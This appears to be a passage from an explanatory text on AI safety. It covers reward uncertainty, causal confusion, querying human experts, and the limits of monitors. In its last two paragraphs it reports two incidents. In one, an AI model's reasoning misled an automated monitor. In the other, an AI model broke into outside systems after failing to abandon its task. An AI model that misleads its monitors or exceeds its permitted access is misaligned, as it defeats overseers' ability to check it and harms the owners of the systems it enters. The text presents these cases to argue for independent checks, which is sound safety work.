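An agent can take into account that its reward may be incomplete. Suppose the dish-washing robot would gain 2 points by using Blast, but there is a 5% chance that the owner values the wallpaper at 100. The expected loss from blasting is then 5 points, which outweighs the gain, so the robot should scrub instead. Marklund and colleagues point out that designers are often uncertain even about their own preferences, because they haven't had time to write them out fully.

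This remedy works only if the wallpaper is still part of the state. Allowing for several possible rewards, like having several goals, can greatly increase the number of distinctions the agent needs. One way to limit the growth is to keep only variables that the agent's actions can affect, or that change the effects of those actions. The robot then tracks the wallpaper, which it can stain, but can ignore the weather. The designer still has to think of including the wallpaper as a variable.

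For rare states, the natural remedy is to split the cells where a mistake would cause a large loss. Watching the lamp is worth 0.1 per minute (a probability of 1 in 10,000 times a loss of 1,000), so a sensor is worthwhile if it costs less than that. The designer can also light the lamp in half of the practice runs, so that the program learns what to do, and restore the true frequency when calculating averages. Similarly, placing coins at random lets the program learn to distinguish features that otherwise coincide. Both methods require someone to suspect which distinction is missing.

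An agent can also hand a decision to a person when it can't tell which cell a state belongs in. Suppose the lamp is hard to see, and a call to an engineer costs 0.5 and reveals whether it is lit. The call is worthwhile if the chance that the lamp is lit is between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 2. Below that range the program should run the machine, and above it the program should stop.

De Haan and colleagues use a version of this in training. Their network learns many policies at once, each of which relies on a different subset of the variables. Several may fit the recordings about equally well but choose different actions in new states, so the system asks the expert about the states where the policies disagree most. If one policy brakes for the pedestrian and another for the dashboard light, a pedestrian with the light off is worth asking about. This method needed far fewer questions than DAgger,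 a standard method that asks the expert about the states the learner reaches. But it works only if one of the candidate policies uses the right variables. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), other fixes for causal confusion have each dealt with a particular case, and asking the expert during operation remains the general but resource-intensive solution.

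Deferring to a person fails when the agent is confidently wrong. The CoinRun agent has no reason to hesitate, because running to the right has always worked. Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation, and its reasoning misled an automated monitor that Anthropic tested on the record of the incident. A check that relies on the agent's own account can repeat the agent's mistake, so a monitor also needs independent evidence, such as whether the network is connected to the internet.

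The agent also needs a way to stop. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abandon its task.
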